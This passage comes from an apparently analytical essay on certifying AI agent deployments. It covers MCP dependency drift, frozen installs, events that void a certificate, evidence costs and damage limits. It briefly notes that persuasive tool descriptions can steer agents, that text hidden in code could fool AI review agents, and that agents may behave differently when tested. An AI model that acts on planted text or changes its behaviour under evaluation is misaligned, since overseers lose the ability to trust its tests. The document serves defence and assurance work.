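All these schemes depend on knowing what they cover from one day to the next. Chi advises users to "pin" MCP servers to one exact version so that nobody can silently swap them. This protects the server's own package but not necessarily the packages it depends on. In *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, Zorz (2026) reports that James Lagermann found one pinned server in Corelight's laboratory had run with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including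 the cryptography library and the MCP toolkit.

The cause was uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. For one community server, uvx ignored the project's lock file and fetched about 60 packages from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. One server started 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy, but the stored copies included 19 builds of the same release. A malicious package that stayed on PyPI for less than an hour, like the second false release of Microsoft Agent Framework, could have been installed during one of those rebuilds.

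Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two companies' catalogues and its own laboratory. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry at each launch, installation or build. The sample is small and may not represent MCP servers in general. Lagermann says every administrator he has talked to used at least one such server, but he may mostly talk to people with similar systems.

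The team also froze five servers. It installed each one once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly and switched off update checks. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages matched the original list every time. So F can keep an installation unchanged for as long as a certificate requires. But frozen software goes out of date. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than those the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of the outdated packages mattered for security. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one.

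A frozen copy also does nothing about changes that A, C and E make on their own computers.

### Changes that should void the certificate

AIUC's submission lists events that should trigger a new assessment, including a new model version, altered instructions, new tools, wider permissions, a different hosting arrangement and a serious incident. If each one voided the whole certificate, F would rarely have a valid one. AIUC prefers to reassess only what a change affects, as long as the institution can show that the rest is unaffected.

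The assume-guarantee table helps to decide what a change affects. A change matters if it alters a promise or a condition that the claim depends on. Its size is a poor guide, as it is for substantial modifications under the Cyber Resilience Act. For the claim about F's payments, the results would be roughly these:

| Change | Effect on the certificate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A replaces the model | Stays valid | The claim doesn't depend on the model |
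| D publishes a new release, and F runs it in the sandbox | Stays valid | The sandbox contains any release |
| D's tool description changes | Stays valid, but F should read the new text | The monitor still checks every payment |
| F adds a tool for signing contracts | Suspended until the examiner has tested the tool | It may offer another way to spend money |
| F raises the daily limit to €10,000 | Void | The certified limit no longer applies |
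| B updates the monitor | Suspended until B and F repeat the tests | The claim depends on its code |
| E stops checking the sender's address | Suspended at once | A stolen token would work from anywhere |

The first three rows would look very different without a monitor and a sandbox. If F relied on the model to refuse doctored receipts, a new model or a new tool description would immediately void the certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a few flattering words could change what an agent does.

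A certificate should sometimes lapse even though nothing has changed. Researchers may find a flaw in a frozen package, or D's volunteers may stop maintaining it. An expiry date covers some of these cases, because F must then ask again even if nobody has sent a warning.

### The cost of evidence and revocation

Most of the evidence can be collected automatically. OWASP's *Software Supply Chain Attacks & Dependency Tampering* (2025), a guide from a software security foundation, lists warning signs such as altered hashes, new dependencies, changed tool definitions and calls to unknown addresses. A program could check F's server for all of these every night. The examiner would also need records of what the agent did. AIUC recommends keeping the inputs, tool calls, permissions and approvals, and treating the model's own explanation of its reasoning as unverified. These records would contain employees'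 names, travel and perhaps medical receipts, so F would have to protect them and eventually delete them.

Expert time costs more than automatic checks. Suppose an expert review of one changed set of dependencies costs €500 (an invented price). At Corelight's rate of 15 sets in five weeks, a server would need about 156 reviews a year, costing €78,000. If B froze the software and updated it once a month, it would need 12 reviews a year, costing €6,000. B could ship the same frozen set to all 500 customers and split the cost, so each would pay €12 a year.

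Marketplaces can share such work even more widely. Docker uses two AI coding agents to review every proposed change to the pinned version of an MCP server in its catalogue. The agents flag risky code, and people make the final decision. This is probably the cheapest way to examine volunteers' software continuously, though an attacker could try to fool the agents with text hidden in the code.

The checks specific to F are harder to share. If the inventory, attacks and drill took an examiner three days at €1,000 a day, F would pay €3,000 a year. That is a lot for a small expense agent whose losses already have a daily limit, but it would be easier to justify for an agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

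People who rely on a certificate need to know when it is revoked. AIUC suggests that an assurance record should show whether a system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. But Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens to an AIUC-1 certificate after a failed quarterly test, so a customer might learn of the failure months later or not at all.

F could build revocation into the agent by having the monitor check the certificate's status each morning and send every claim to a manager if the certificate is not listed as valid. At 40 claims a day and two minutes per claim, this would take the manager 80 minutes a day, which is tolerable for a few days. An attacker who only wanted to cause trouble could set off false alarms, so F should suspend automatic payments only for changes that affect the certificate's claim.

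### Bounds instead of certificates

Sceptics argue that nobody can certify an environment that changes this often, and that companies should settle for limiting the damage an agent can do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give them good evidence. They write that current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording, only partly capture real conditions, and can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when tested. The agencies advise companies to assume agents may behave unexpectedly, use them only for low-risk tasks, and put containment and reversibility before efficiency.

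Even 300 tests without a failure are weak grounds for certifying that an agent will behave well. A determined attacker could still find a failure the tests missed, and the next version of the model may respond differently.

But a limit also needs testing. F may believe that it can't lose more than €2,000 a day and be wrong, because D can read the payment token or because the agent can also pay through a browser. An examiner can look for these faults, and most of what they find will still be true after A changes its model. An examiner can therefore certify a limit, as the examination of F's installation does.

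The sceptics are still right about harm that nobody can limit in advance or undo afterwards. F can cap payments and recover some of the money, but it can't undo the copying of a mailbox. An examiner could confirm that the agent's token opens only the claims mailbox and that F deletes old claims after a fixed time. But neither F nor its examiner can check whether a thief is reading the remaining messages at C.
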